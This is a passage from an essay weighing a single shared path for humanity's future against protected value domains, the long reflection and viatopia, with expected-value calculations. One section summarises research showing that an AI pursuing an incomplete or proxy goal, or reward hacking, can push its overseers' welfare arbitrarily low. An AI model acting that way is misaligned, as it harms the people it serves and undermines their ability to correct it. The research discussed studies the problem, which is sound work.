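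The factors may also not be independent. People wise enough to treat digital minds well might be wise about other things too. If five factors always had the same score, the expected product would be one sixth instead of one thirty-second.

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. They define value in terms of gambles, so people who accept the conclusion should hope for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction rather than the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that it might still be wrong to choose such a gamble for other people. Readers who find even hoping for it absurd may reasonably doubt that small flaws make a future so much worse.

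Even if only a narrow range of futures would be great, people might reach one by aiming for it. As Forethought points out, very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. But engineers could see when an aircraft crashed, while the inhabitants of a common-sense utopia might get no comparable sign that they had gone wrong.

Fragility also creates a problem for protected domains. Some groups might live short natural lives while others enhanced themselves and lived extremely long ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that if inequality is bad in itself, such a future could involve a moral catastrophe. Dividing the future would then be a moral error itself, even though its purpose was to contain such errors.

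### Powerful agents with incomplete goals

Research on AI gives another reason to worry about small omissions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. In the paper's example, a website's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. They set the recommendation system to maximise revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than wellbeing. The total value to the designers rises at first, then falls as the system diverts users' limited attention from everything its goal leaves out.

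The general model has L attributes, and the robot's goal mentions J of them, with J smaller than L. The person always prefers more of every attribute, but limited resources mean that more of one eventually requires less of another. The robot pushes its goal as high as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this will eventually bring the person's utility below any level one cares to name if two conditions hold:

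- For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one attribute that the goal omits can fall low enough.

Diminishing returns can satisfy the compactness condition, for instance when each extra unit of an attribute brings less and less benefit relative to the resources it uses. This holds provided that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and that extra units always use a non-negligible amount of resources. Given both conditions, it does not matter which attributes the goal mentions or what method the robot uses.

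The condition about omitted attributes limits the result. Diversity of content, for example, cannot fall below zero. If a website with no diversity were dull but tolerable, the theorem would not imply that leaving diversity out of the goal leads to disaster.

The person can avoid the bad result in two ways. A robot that kept every unmentioned attribute unchanged would do no hidden damage, though it is hard to build a robot that protects many things nobody has listed. The person could also reset the goal at regular intervals to the attributes that matter most at the time. This works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. The theorem is therefore an argument against fixed goals. A single civilisation might avoid the problem if it could keep correcting its AI, but a protected domain with an unalterable goal would still face it.

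Later researchers have studied this problem as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that, across a wide range of environments and goals, pursuing an imperfect goal beyond some critical point often reduced success at the true one. A likely reason, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), is that strong optimisation leads a system to unusual outputs, which its human or automated evaluators have had little practice scoring. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that, as very large errors in the measure become more common relative to variation in the true goal, further optimisation goes from useless to harmful.

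Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information designers would have to supply to make a fixed goal safe for a very capable AI. They consider goals that score outcomes instead of actions, and prove that

information needed ≥ (1 / p) × D.

A capable AI has some probability of bringing about each outcome if it tries, and p is the highest of these probabilities. D measures the gap between the safety that the designers want and the result of optimising a goal unrelated to theirs, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. A low p increases the total because the AI may be unable to reach the outcomes the designers prefer, so they need to identify many safe ones.

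Marklund and colleagues think the total would usually be prohibitive. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But designers who would accept any safe outcome do not need to describe one in full. In the paper's simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose that one in a hundred is safe, the AI must reach a safe one at least half the time, and p is one in a million. The formula then gives about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes. The total would be prohibitive only if safe outcomes were far rarer or p were far lower.

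The proof also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. An extended version lets the AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Human values are probably more orderly than that, since someone who objects to one form of torture will usually object to the rest.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an AI with an imperfect goal can do better than no AI, provided that its capabilities are limited enough. This is a reason to limit how effectively an agent can pursue a flawed goal. A protected domain instead limits how much the agent controls, so a superintelligent AI that stayed inside one galaxy could still ruin everything in it.

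### Limits on loss and on authority

Borders could protect everyone outside a domain that adopts mistaken values. If a thousand domains each control a thousandth of humanity's resources, a domain whose specification of values wastes its entire share loses only a thousandth of the total. This holds only if the damage stays inside, the domains do not all make the same mistake, and a failed domain is merely worthless. A domain full of suffering could be worse than an empty one. Borders also limit how much the best specification can achieve, so limiting losses this way does not necessarily raise the expected value of the future.

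The moral argument for domains comes from the liberal tradition. As *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* explains it, individuals and groups should be free to pursue what they value so long as they leave others free to do the same. No agent may impose its values on others, however wise it is, and that includes a superintelligent AI confident that it has found the correct morality. Liberals of this kind would not object if everyone freely joined one religion, but they would object if people joined because a richer sect had left its rivals no other way to survive.

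Critics can answer that any framework imposes some values. Children have to live by their community's values if the law lets it raise them as it likes, and parents have to accept outsiders' values if the law intervenes. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* mentions religious education, family practices and community sanctions as areas where people already disagree about when intervention protects individuals and when it disrespects a community. The framework also needs people who disagree about almost everything to accept the same ground rules. Someone whose faith requires the whole world to obey it cannot sincerely accept them. Supporters can correctly reply that a short list of prohibitions imposes much less than a complete specification, but in doing so they concede that domains do not entirely avoid the problem of authority.

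### Four designs

Political philosophers designed protected domains mainly with human communities on Earth in mind. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended "experiments of living", in which people try out different ways of life. Nozick set out his framework for utopia in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Chandran Kukathas's *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) compares a free society to islands in a sea of mutual toleration. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined real islands in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014).

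| | Who guarantees the domain | What nobody may do | How borders change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mill** | The state, so long as the public accepts his principle | Harm others, or sell themselves into slavery | Citizens and lawmakers revise their view of what counts as harm |
| **Nozick** | A minimal state | Use force, steal, defraud or break contracts | People claim or buy land and join or leave communities |
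| **Kukathas** | Groups that tolerate one another, and a state that only keeps the peace | Attack other groups, or forcibly stop members from leaving | Members leave, and groups split or merge |
| **Alexander** | A central government called UniGov | Attack or pollute other islands, or trap people on their own | Dissatisfied people settle an empty island |

Mill's basic domain is a person's own conduct. He argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and he thought the pressure of custom could be as oppressive as law. He extended the idea to communities when he discussed the Mormons, who had moved to Utah. He strongly disapproved of polygamy, but he thought nobody had the right to suppress it by force as long as the Mormons attacked no one and let anyone leave who wanted to. But his principle gave them no legal protection when the United States government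 later pressed them to give up polygamy. Mill also excluded from the principle children and societies he considered backward, so whoever decides which groups are mature enough for a domain has a great deal of power.

Nozick would let communities be much stricter than the state that protects them. A community could require its members to share all property or follow a religious rule, provided they had joined voluntarily. Unlike Mill, he would even let people sell themselves into slavery and so permanently give up their freedom to choose. Nozick protects the framework by giving individuals rights that even the state may not violate. He also thought people would have less reason to capture a minimal state, because it would have few favours to hand out. But its courts and police would still have to be strong enough to stop the most powerful community from conquering the rest.

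Kukathas denies that any authority should enforce a common view of justice across all groups. He would let communities keep customs that most liberals find abhorrent, including harsh ways of raising children. Members may leave, but the community has no duty to make leaving easy, and critics doubt that the right to leave protects them adequately. His domains would be somewhat protected from a central power that changed its mind, because it would have no authority to reform them, but less protected from a strong neighbour that stopped being tolerant.

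Alexander gives his central government, UniGov, more to do. Besides preventing war and controlling pollution, it makes sure that children on every island learn about the other islands and know they can leave. This resembles Tegmark's sectors, except that humans are in charge. Borders are easy to change because there are plenty of empty islands where a group that loses an argument can start again. Once people had claimed all the land, or all the reachable galaxies, a new group could get a domain only if an existing one gave up territory. The system also depends on UniGov keeping its promises, and it is uncertain whether any such guarantee would last.

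### Treating disagreement as permanent

All four designs make more sense if people will go on disagreeing. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) start from this assumption in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They think a lot of work on AI safety relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which holds that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would reach the same values. They reject the axiom and explore what follows, much as mathematicians can replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and get a different but consistent geometry.

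Leibo and colleagues cite studies in which disagreements persisted despite more education, information and time to think. The people in these studies were in ordinary conditions, so someone who believes that values would converge under ideal conditions can reply that nobody has tested those. Their better argument is the practical one that people have to live together now, and manage to do so without agreeing. Legislators who oppose each other on most issues still pass laws by following the legislature's procedures, and people accept a judge's unwelcome ruling because they regard the process as valid. Compliance is sometimes forced, as when the federal government enforced school desegregation in the United States, but even that did not require everyone to share the same values.

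They propose four principles for AI:

- **Contextual grounding:** AI systems should have information about the situation, such as people's roles and local customs.
- **Community customisation:** Communities should shape the rules for the AI they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- **Continual adaptation:** AI should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- **Polycentric governance:** Users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority through overlapping institutions.

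The last principle matters most for mistaken values, because Leibo and colleagues want to stop any person, group or AI from gaining overwhelming power. But their communities are less secure than protected domains, because none has a guaranteed territory or share of resources, and groups often press their norms on outsiders, as when environmentalists lobby for laws that bind everyone. In a version posted on the forum LessWrong, Leibo and colleagues suggest that many specialised systems could share one underlying model, with its provider maintaining the basic safety rules and others customising the rest. If most communities relied on the same model, its provider would have considerable power over all of them.

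Several LessWrong commenters said the post misdescribed the people it criticised. One wrote that few rationalists think humans ought to agree on values, and that coherent extrapolated volition acts only where human values already cohere. Another said that people worried about human extinction mostly want to match an AI's goals to human goals, rather than find the universe's objective morality. These comments are largely right as a defence of Yudkowsky, since the AI he proposed would leave a question open if people's extrapolated wishes conflicted. Leibo and colleagues replied that somebody has to measure coherence in practice, and that the result could look exactly like imposed agreement to people from another culture. That is a fair objection to any actual attempt, even if Yudkowsky never assumed that everyone would converge.

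Another commenter liked the picture of a patchwork society but thought that some practices are atrocities even when a community considers them essential to its culture. Leibo and colleagues say they would still defend rules against extreme acts such as war crimes, but as practical supports for coexistence rather than as timeless truths. That gives outsiders a clear reason to stop a community that threatens its neighbours, but a much weaker reason to help the victims of one that is cruel only to its own members.

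### Whether domains learn from each other

Supporters often claim that domains would correct errors as well as contain them, because people could see which ways of life worked. Mill wanted local authorities to hold most of the power while a central body collected the results of their experiments and passed them on. Nozick compared his framework to a filter, in which people would try many communities and abandon the ones they disliked. He thought this more promising than designing a perfect society in advance. In the United States, supporters of federalism call the states laboratories of democracy, a phrase that goes back to a 1932 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis.

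The political scientist Craig Volden tested the idea in *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006). Congress had created the Children's Health Insurance Program in 1997 and given the states considerable freedom to design their own versions. Volden paired each state with every other state in each year from 1998 to 2001, and examined whether the first had changed its policy to be more like the second's. States were more likely to copy those that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. They were also more likely to copy similar states. The study is good evidence that governments can learn from success, although it covers one programme over four years.

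*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008), by Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter, is less encouraging. It shows that much of what looks like copying could come from governments learning only from their own experience. Two states might each try a policy, find that it fails and switch to the same alternative. If one switched a year later, it would appear to have followed the other. Volden's earlier study reduces this problem by checking whether successful states were more likely to be copied, but it cannot rule out every common cause.

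Ideology can also discourage governments from learning from each other. In experiments for *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (2017), Daniel Butler, Volden and two colleagues told American city officials about other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures and offered them a chance to learn more. Officials ideologically inclined against a policy were less willing to learn more, but the bias shrank when they were told that the policy had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2022), by Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim, examined more than 700 state policies and found that geographical closeness best predicted where a policy spread in the second half of the twentieth century, but political alignment has been the best predictor since 2000.

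Ineffective ideas can also spread. In the 1980s, American students built shantytowns on campuses to persuade their universities to sell investments linked to South Africa. The sociologist Sarah Soule found that the tactic spread from campus to campus even though it did not make universities sell any sooner.

Learning between domains with different values would be even harder. Most people agree that more poor children should have health insurance, so one state can easily recognise another's success. But a community devoted to prayer might see a neighbour's rapid economic growth as a warning. Leibo and colleagues suspect that even standards of evidence differ between cultures, so two communities could watch the same experiment and disagree about what happened. Domains could probably teach each other medicine or better ways to run a court, but they would have more trouble showing each other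 that their basic values were wrong, which is the error that matters most here.

Strong protection might make this worse. A domain with a permanent claim to its resources loses little by ignoring neighbours that do better. If it can also keep out foreign ideas, its members may never learn that anyone lives differently.

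## The case for postponing the choice

Someone can accept much of what both sides say and still think it is too soon to choose between them. Humanity may one day learn that one set of values deserves most of its resources, or that several do. If it has already committed to one value specification, or promised every group a permanent share of the galaxies, it may be unable to act on the discovery. People who favour postponement therefore see both commitments as premature and want to avoid them for now.

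### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known version of this position in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimates a one in six chance that humanity will destroy its long-term potential within the next hundred years, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse, or a permanent dystopia. He argues that humanity's most urgent task is to reach existential security, where such risks are low and stay low. It should then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best, a period he calls the long reflection, and only afterwards try to achieve its potential.

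Ord thinks humanity could at least work out how much certainty and agreement it needs before taking an irreversible step, though he does not expect complete certainty or universal agreement. His examples include genetic improvement of human biology and letting people adopt "a stunning diversity of new biological forms". The second could close off options even though it seems to keep them open, because humanity might never reunite once it had split into several species with different minds and needs.

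Estimates of how long the reflection should last range from centuries to a million years. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea, including an interview in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years. Because humanity might last for billions of years, he compares them to someone who thinks for a few minutes before choosing a career. To prepare, he would promote things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as intelligence, empathy and knowledge of the world. He thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AIs to find out what is right and then do it, but they could supply arguments for people to judge.

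In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2026) objects that the word "reflection" makes it sound as if people lack only time to think. He thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, do not realise how bad they are, care a lot about status, and are easy to manipulate with flattery or clever arguments. Even so, humans have somehow made moral progress over a very long period. Dai wants to preserve the conditions that allowed this progress and give nobody the power to derail it permanently.

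Ord replied in the comments on Dai's post that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He wants philosophy, politics, civil society and religion to keep improving people's morals in their usual messy way, ideally for thousands of years and without formal structure. He would delay only radical choices, such as building superintelligence or scattering humanity across the galaxy. Meanwhile, people could develop narrower and safer tools, such as software that proves theorems.

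They still disagree about the order of events. Ord would deal with the urgent dangers before humanity reflects. Dai doubts that anyone can make humanity secure until the correction is largely complete, because flawed people could misdirect it or end it early through overconfidence. If he is right, the wait would be most dangerous at the start, when the people in charge least understood their own faults.

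### Viatopia

In January 2026 MacAskill proposed a broader goal that he calls viatopia, a state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia might look like. But Ord places the long reflection before superintelligence, while MacAskill mainly asks what should come after it.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and tries to build it. Writers since Plato have described supposedly perfect societies that later readers found appalling, and MacAskill expects that today's utopias would look no better to future readers. He also contrasts viatopia with piecemeal reform, which deals with the most urgent problems one by one. He sees much to like in this approach but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, a reformer might want to speed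 up AI to cure diseases, even though slowing it down would give society time to become wiser and safer.

Aiming for a waystation gives people a standard for such choices even if they don't know the destination, just as people lost in the wilderness can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know which way to walk. MacAskill's provisional list of what a society needs includes material wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, a very low risk of catastrophe, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. Piecemeal reformers want most of these things too, so the two approaches differ mainly when a short-term gain would close off later choices.

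MacAskill also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, he compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the United States Constitution, which settled on a process of deliberation that left room for experiment. But the convention also made substantive decisions that were hard to change. It stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and no amendment may take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. People who set up a deliberative process can easily put some of their own values and interests into it.

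### What a delay is worth

Economists worked out the basic argument for waiting in 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it for the time being. The owner of an intact valley can still build a dam later, but nobody can restore a valley after flooding it. If the owner expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, comparing expected payoffs using only present knowledge undervalues preservation, because it ignores the chance to act on the new information. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. It applies even to people who are indifferent to risk and care only about the average result.

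The reversible choice has extra value, called option value, because it lets people learn before they commit. Suppose humanity's best guess about values has a 0.6 chance of being right. A future guided by the right values is worth 100, and one guided by the wrong values is worth nothing, so committing now is worth 60. Waiting loses 5% of the value, so the right choice will be worth 95 later. If people learn nothing, they will act on the same guess and get 0.6 × 95, or 57, and waiting will have been a small mistake. If waiting reveals the answer, they will get 95, and the difference of 38 is the option value.

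People might also lose control of the choice while they wait, for instance because a coup or a rival's AI settles the matter for them. Let k be the chance of this, and assume that the future is then worth nothing. If q is the chance of choosing correctly after the wait, waiting is better when

(1 − k) × 95 × q > 60.

If waiting reveals the answer, the chance of being right (q) is 1, and waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of losing control (k) is below about 37%. If waiting only raises q to 0.7, k must be below about 10%. If q stays below about 0.63, waiting is a mistake even with no danger of losing control.

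These numbers are invented, but varying them shows which assumptions matter most. Removing the 5% loss from delay would raise the two limits only to 40% and 14%. The loss from a mistake matters more. If a future guided by the wrong values were worth 50, committing now would be worth 80, and there would be less reason to wait.

| | Highest acceptable k if a wrong choice is worth nothing | Highest acceptable k if a wrong choice is worth 50 |
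|---|---|---|
| **Waiting reveals the answer** | 37% | 16% |
| **Waiting raises the chance of being right from 0.6 to 0.7** | 10% | 1% |

The case for postponement, like the case for domains, is much stronger if moderate moral errors waste most of the future's value. It is also stronger for people with little confidence in their present values. If a wrong choice is worth nothing, someone whose chance of being right would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 if they waited could accept a risk of almost 30% in postponing.

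The length of the wait matters because the risk of losing control accumulates. To keep the total risk to 37% over 10,000 years, humanity would have to keep the average yearly risk to about one in 22,000. Keeping the total to 10% would require about one in 97,000. Over ten years, the same totals would allow yearly risks of about 4.5% and 1%, respectively. Ord calculates that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of the future, so lost resources are not the main worry. But no government has lasted close to 10,000 years, so a reflection that long would have to survive many changes of government.

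Reflection might be much quicker with AI. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post that supports the idea, suggests that AI could eventually make more progress in a few years than humans could in a thousand. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, considers a planet-sized computer that could repeat all the thinking in human history a million times a second, but objects that humanity could set itself on a disastrous course while building it. A short reflection also seems to need the powerful AI that Ord wants to delay. People who favour postponement therefore have to decide whether it is more dangerous to build that AI early or to hold the world back for centuries without it.

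A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* commented that any step in an argument can be wrong, so people who reason for a long time without trying anything are likely to reach wrong conclusions. The reader would let humanity reflect while it expands into space. Experience does correct some moral views, but people can get much of that experience from small experiments on Earth, which are easier to abandon than a settlement around another star.

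Keeping the choice open is also valuable only if the people who eventually make it are likely to choose well. In an essay that MichaelA quotes, the researcher Lukas Gloor makes this point against people who want to prevent extinction now and leave moral philosophy to their descendants. If careful and compassionate people end up in control, most of the worst outcomes will already have been avoided. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return and such people are not in control.

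A review of Ord's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds that survivors might be trapped in a dystopia worse than extinction. The worked example leaves out this possibility because it gives a loss of control a value of zero. If losing control led to a future as bad as the best one is good, the limits of 37% and 10% would fall to about 18% and 4%. How much weight to give that danger is itself a moral question, and the review argues that humanity needs better answers to such questions before any long reflection begins.

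### Whether humanity could wait

Stocker's main objection is that humanity could not make itself safe without making the decisions it meant to postpone. Ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. People might not make sacrifices for a 10,000-year project unless they lived much longer. But world government and radically longer lives are choices the reflection is supposed to consider. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls this the central paradox of the approach.

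Ord would keep the early decisions as small as possible. He suspects that the best route to safety is a bare minimum of binding international rules, enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He rejects running the world as one big country because it could become totalitarian or make bad values permanent. Minimal rules are a reasonable answer for weapons that are hard to make and easy to detect. A ban on superintelligence that had to last for centuries would be more demanding, because computers are everywhere and are likely to keep improving.

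It is also unclear who could say the reflection was finished. Stocker wonders why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop. If Berlin was right that some basic values have no common measure, they might never find a single answer. MacAskill allows for this and suggests that civilisation could then compromise, with one part devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and another to pure bliss. But somebody would have to decide that further argument was useless, and whichever group was losing would have a motive to say so early.

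Ord avoids setting a single end date by letting people adopt each radical technology once they have judged it worthwhile. This seems better than waiting until moral philosophy is complete, since humanity could approve a cure for ageing long before it agreed on what to do with the galaxies. People would still need a rule about who judges each case and how sure they must be. An expiry date set in advance would remove that discretion, but it might arrive before people had learned anything useful.

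Hanson (2021) argues in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that the plan misunderstands how societies change. Many small, correlated choices can add up within a few decades to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. No single decision led to cities being built around the car, for example, but rebuilding them now would be very expensive. To stop all such change for centuries, an authority would have to interfere in people's lives far more than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson says it would deserve the name "world government".

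He also expects the pause to change the people who live through it. They would get used to a static world of moral debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal to end it, and it might last forever.

Ord calls this a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill has proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over. He is right, but Hanson's point about small choices still matters. If Ord allows ordinary change to continue, society may drift into a state it cannot easily leave. If he tries to prevent the drift, he needs the intrusive control he says he does not want. The best reply is probably that postponement only has to protect the largest choices. After several centuries of drift, the other galaxies would still be unclaimed, though the people deciding what to do with them might have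 worse values than people have now.

Several people defended the long reflection in the comments on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a 2021 forum post. One argued that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction, or than a future in which economic pressure reshapes copied human minds. Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes a society of such copies, replied that he would prefer an unconstrained version of that society to an eternal reflection. The dispute is therefore partly about values, so better predictions would not settle it. Another commenter expected people to build very capable AI within a century or two, so a reflection lasting many centuries might finish too late to matter. Ord can answer this only by arguing for delaying that AI too, which makes enforcement more important.

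An agreement to wait is hard to enforce because the first group to break it and settle the galaxy could gain an enormous amount. Stocker argues that if everyone knew this, they would expect the reflection to fail and have even less reason to wait, so the chance of completing it would be zero. That is too strong, since groups will often keep an agreement if cheats are likely to be caught and punished. But the organisation enforcing this one would have to be able to stop every government and company on Earth from building superintelligence or launching settlers. That would make it close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and it could use the pause to make its own values permanent.

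Some people who worry about catastrophe accept this and want one powerful actor to guide humanity through the dangerous period. MacAskill told Wiblin that this view is not insane, but he rejects it. He thinks any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views, and that people who win total power are often unusually cruel. They would also have no equals to tell them they were wrong. He would prefer a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence, because one country is more likely to become authoritarian than every member of a coalition is. Such a coalition could also enforce a delay, though its members might come to enjoy their power and agree to keep it.

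### Competing claims to flexibility

People who favour a shared path can argue that it is more flexible. A single authority that keeps the galaxies unclaimed can still divide them later, but nobody can recall settlers who have left with permanent title to their territory. Yudkowsky's extrapolation procedure would also leave unsettled questions open.

Supporters of domains reply that a society with one set of values may lose the people who would notice its mistakes. Separate communities preserve several ways of life and the people who understand them from experience. If one way of life turned out to be best, the other communities could adopt it. In an interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill considers giving each of ten billion people about a thousand galaxies and letting them trade. He thinks the outcome would be pretty good, but he worries that many people might miss the correct moral view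 if there is one.

Domains provide more flexibility if their borders can change. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes that supporters of a waystation want to keep options open only until people know enough to decide, while liberals may want to permanently protect freedom and the right to leave. A bargain that permanently fixed everyone's share of the universe would deliberately give up that flexibility.

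The two sides are also trying to preserve different options. A world government could leave every galaxy empty for 10,000 years while teaching every child the same morality. Humanity would then still be free to choose how to use the galaxies, but might have forgotten the alternatives to that morality. A thousand domains with permanent borders could keep those alternatives alive, but if people discovered that one domain was far better than the rest, it could get more room only if the others agreed.

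## Whether dividing the future raises its expected value

A person who does not know which values are correct can still compare the expected value of a shared path with that of protected domains. Which is higher depends mainly on how much better the future gets as the correct value system controls more of it.

### How value grows with resources

Suppose humanity has narrowed its options to three value systems. The first has a 0.4 chance of being correct, and the other two have a 0.3 chance each. Only the correct system produces any value, and it would produce a value of 1 with all of humanity's resources. On a shared path, humanity follows the system most likely to be correct, so the expected value is 0.4 × 1, or 0.40. If each system gets a third of the resources, the correct one is certain to have a third, and the expected value is however much it can produce with that share.

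If value is linear in resources, a third of the resources produces a third of the value. Division then yields 0.33, less than the shared path, because it takes resources from the most likely system and gives them to less likely ones. If value grows with the square root of resources, so that a civilisation must be four times as large to be twice as good, a third of the resources produces √(1/3), or 0.58, and division does better than the shared path. Its advantage is larger still if a small share is enough for the correct system to achieve nearly 1 inside its own domain, for instance because one happy planet is nearly as good as a billion. But if the correct system needs more than a third of the resources to achieve anything, equal division yields nothing.

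Division can be better even if value levels off fairly slowly. If a share s of the resources produces a value of s^a, then a = 1 is the linear case and a = 0.5 is the square root. Dividing the resources into equal thirds has a higher expected value than the shared path whenever a is below about 0.83.

The shares can also be unequal. Under the square-root rule, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the probabilities, which gives the first system 47% of the resources and each of the others 26%. That raises the expected value only from 0.577 to 0.583. Unequal shares matter more to someone who is nearly certain. If the first system had a 0.9 chance of being correct and the others 0.05 each, equal thirds would yield 0.58, far less than the shared path's 0.90. Giving each unlikely system 0.3% of the resources would yield slightly more than 0.90. So a confident person who accepts the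 square-root rule has reason to set aside domains for dissenters, but only small ones.

The threshold case depends on the number of domains. Some views might need a large share of resources because they value a single project too large for a smaller civilisation to finish. If the project needed between a third and a half of all resources, three equal domains would yield nothing, but two equal domains would yield 0.4 + 0.3, or 0.70. If it needed more than half, only one system could succeed, and the shared path would be best.

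Common sense suggests that value levels off quickly. *Beyond Existential Risk* grants that hardly anyone would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But total utilitarianism, which measures a future by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is linear, so twice as many equally happy people are twice as good.

Even people who think value levels off may have to act as if it were linear. If the universe contains many alien civilisations, humanity's whole future adds only a little to the total, and a short stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight. The shared path would then have the higher expected value again, 0.40 to 0.33. This argument assumes that the curve applies to the universe as a whole and not to each civilisation separately. Oddly, how humans should divide their galaxies would then depend on how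 many aliens live beyond them.

### When the wrong values do harm

The calculation so far assumes that wrong systems only waste their resources. Suppose instead that a wrong system would produce a value of −0.5 if it controlled everything, and that its harm is proportional to the resources it controls. The shared path is then worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.10. Under equal division, the two wrong systems always hold two thirds of the resources, so their harm reduces the total value by 0.33.

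| How the correct system's value grows | One path, no harm | Equal thirds, no harm | One path, with harm | Equal thirds, with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In proportion to resources** | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| **With the square root** | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| **A small share suffices** | 0.40 | nearly 1 | 0.10 | nearly 0.67 |
| **More than a third needed** | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.33 |

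Harm of this kind lowers every figure but doesn't change their order, because wrong systems control a similar share either way, 60% on average on the shared path and 67% under division. With the square-root rule, the shared path would have a higher expected value than division only if a wrong system did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as the best future does good.

The shared path can come out ahead if a small domain can do harm out of proportion to its size. If harm, too, grows with the square root of resources, each wrong domain does 0.29 worth of harm, and the expected value of division falls from the 0.24 in the table to zero, below the shared path's 0.10. Division also makes some harm certain, whereas the shared path has a 40% chance of avoiding harm altogether. Someone who cared above all about preventing atrocities might prefer that chance, whichever option had the higher expected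 value.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a reason to take harm very seriously if a small share of the future is enough to achieve nearly all the possible good. Making a wonderful society ten times larger may not make it ten times better, but a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. So there could be a limit to how good the future can be, but not to how bad. The paper estimates that humanity could reach about 10^22 star systems. If one happy solar system already provided nearly all the good there could be, a future that used every star for torture would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Division gains at most 0.6 in the table, so a tiny increase in the chance that some domain deliberately produced suffering on that scale would outweigh the gain.

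The assumption that wrong systems achieve nothing also exaggerates the difference between the arrangements. If moral errors did less damage than the fragility argument implies, and a wrong system achieved half as much as the correct one, the expected value in the linear case would be 0.70 for the shared path and 0.67 for equal division. Expected value would then give little reason to choose one over the other.

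### Futures between the best and the worthless

Bostrom has suggested that people who want to do the most good should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance that humanity avoids existential catastrophe. The rule works well if nearly every possible future is either very good or close to worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that division would produce many futures in between.

If one use of resources is thousands of times better than any other, and the people who favour it get 30% of space, the future would achieve roughly 30% of its potential value. Raising their share to 31% would add about one percentage point without making extinction any less likely. Individuals could also split their resources, using some for themselves, some for what is truly valuable and some for a mistaken ideal. A ceiling on value would make outcomes all-or-nothing again only if the other groups produced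 nothing bad.

The argument is most persuasive if there are only a few groups. With millions of groups whose values varied independently, good and bad domains would average out, and most divided futures might be worth about the same. It would then be hard to change the average, and surviving until the division could again matter most. With few groups or many, if value is linear, dividing resources in proportion to the probabilities makes extreme results less likely but does not raise the expected value.

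### Trade between value systems

The arithmetic so far leaves out any dealings between domains. In moral trade, groups make exchanges that leave each better off by its own moral view. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about littering. If Bob agrees to recycle in return for Annie agreeing to stop littering, both think the world has improved, though neither has changed their mind.

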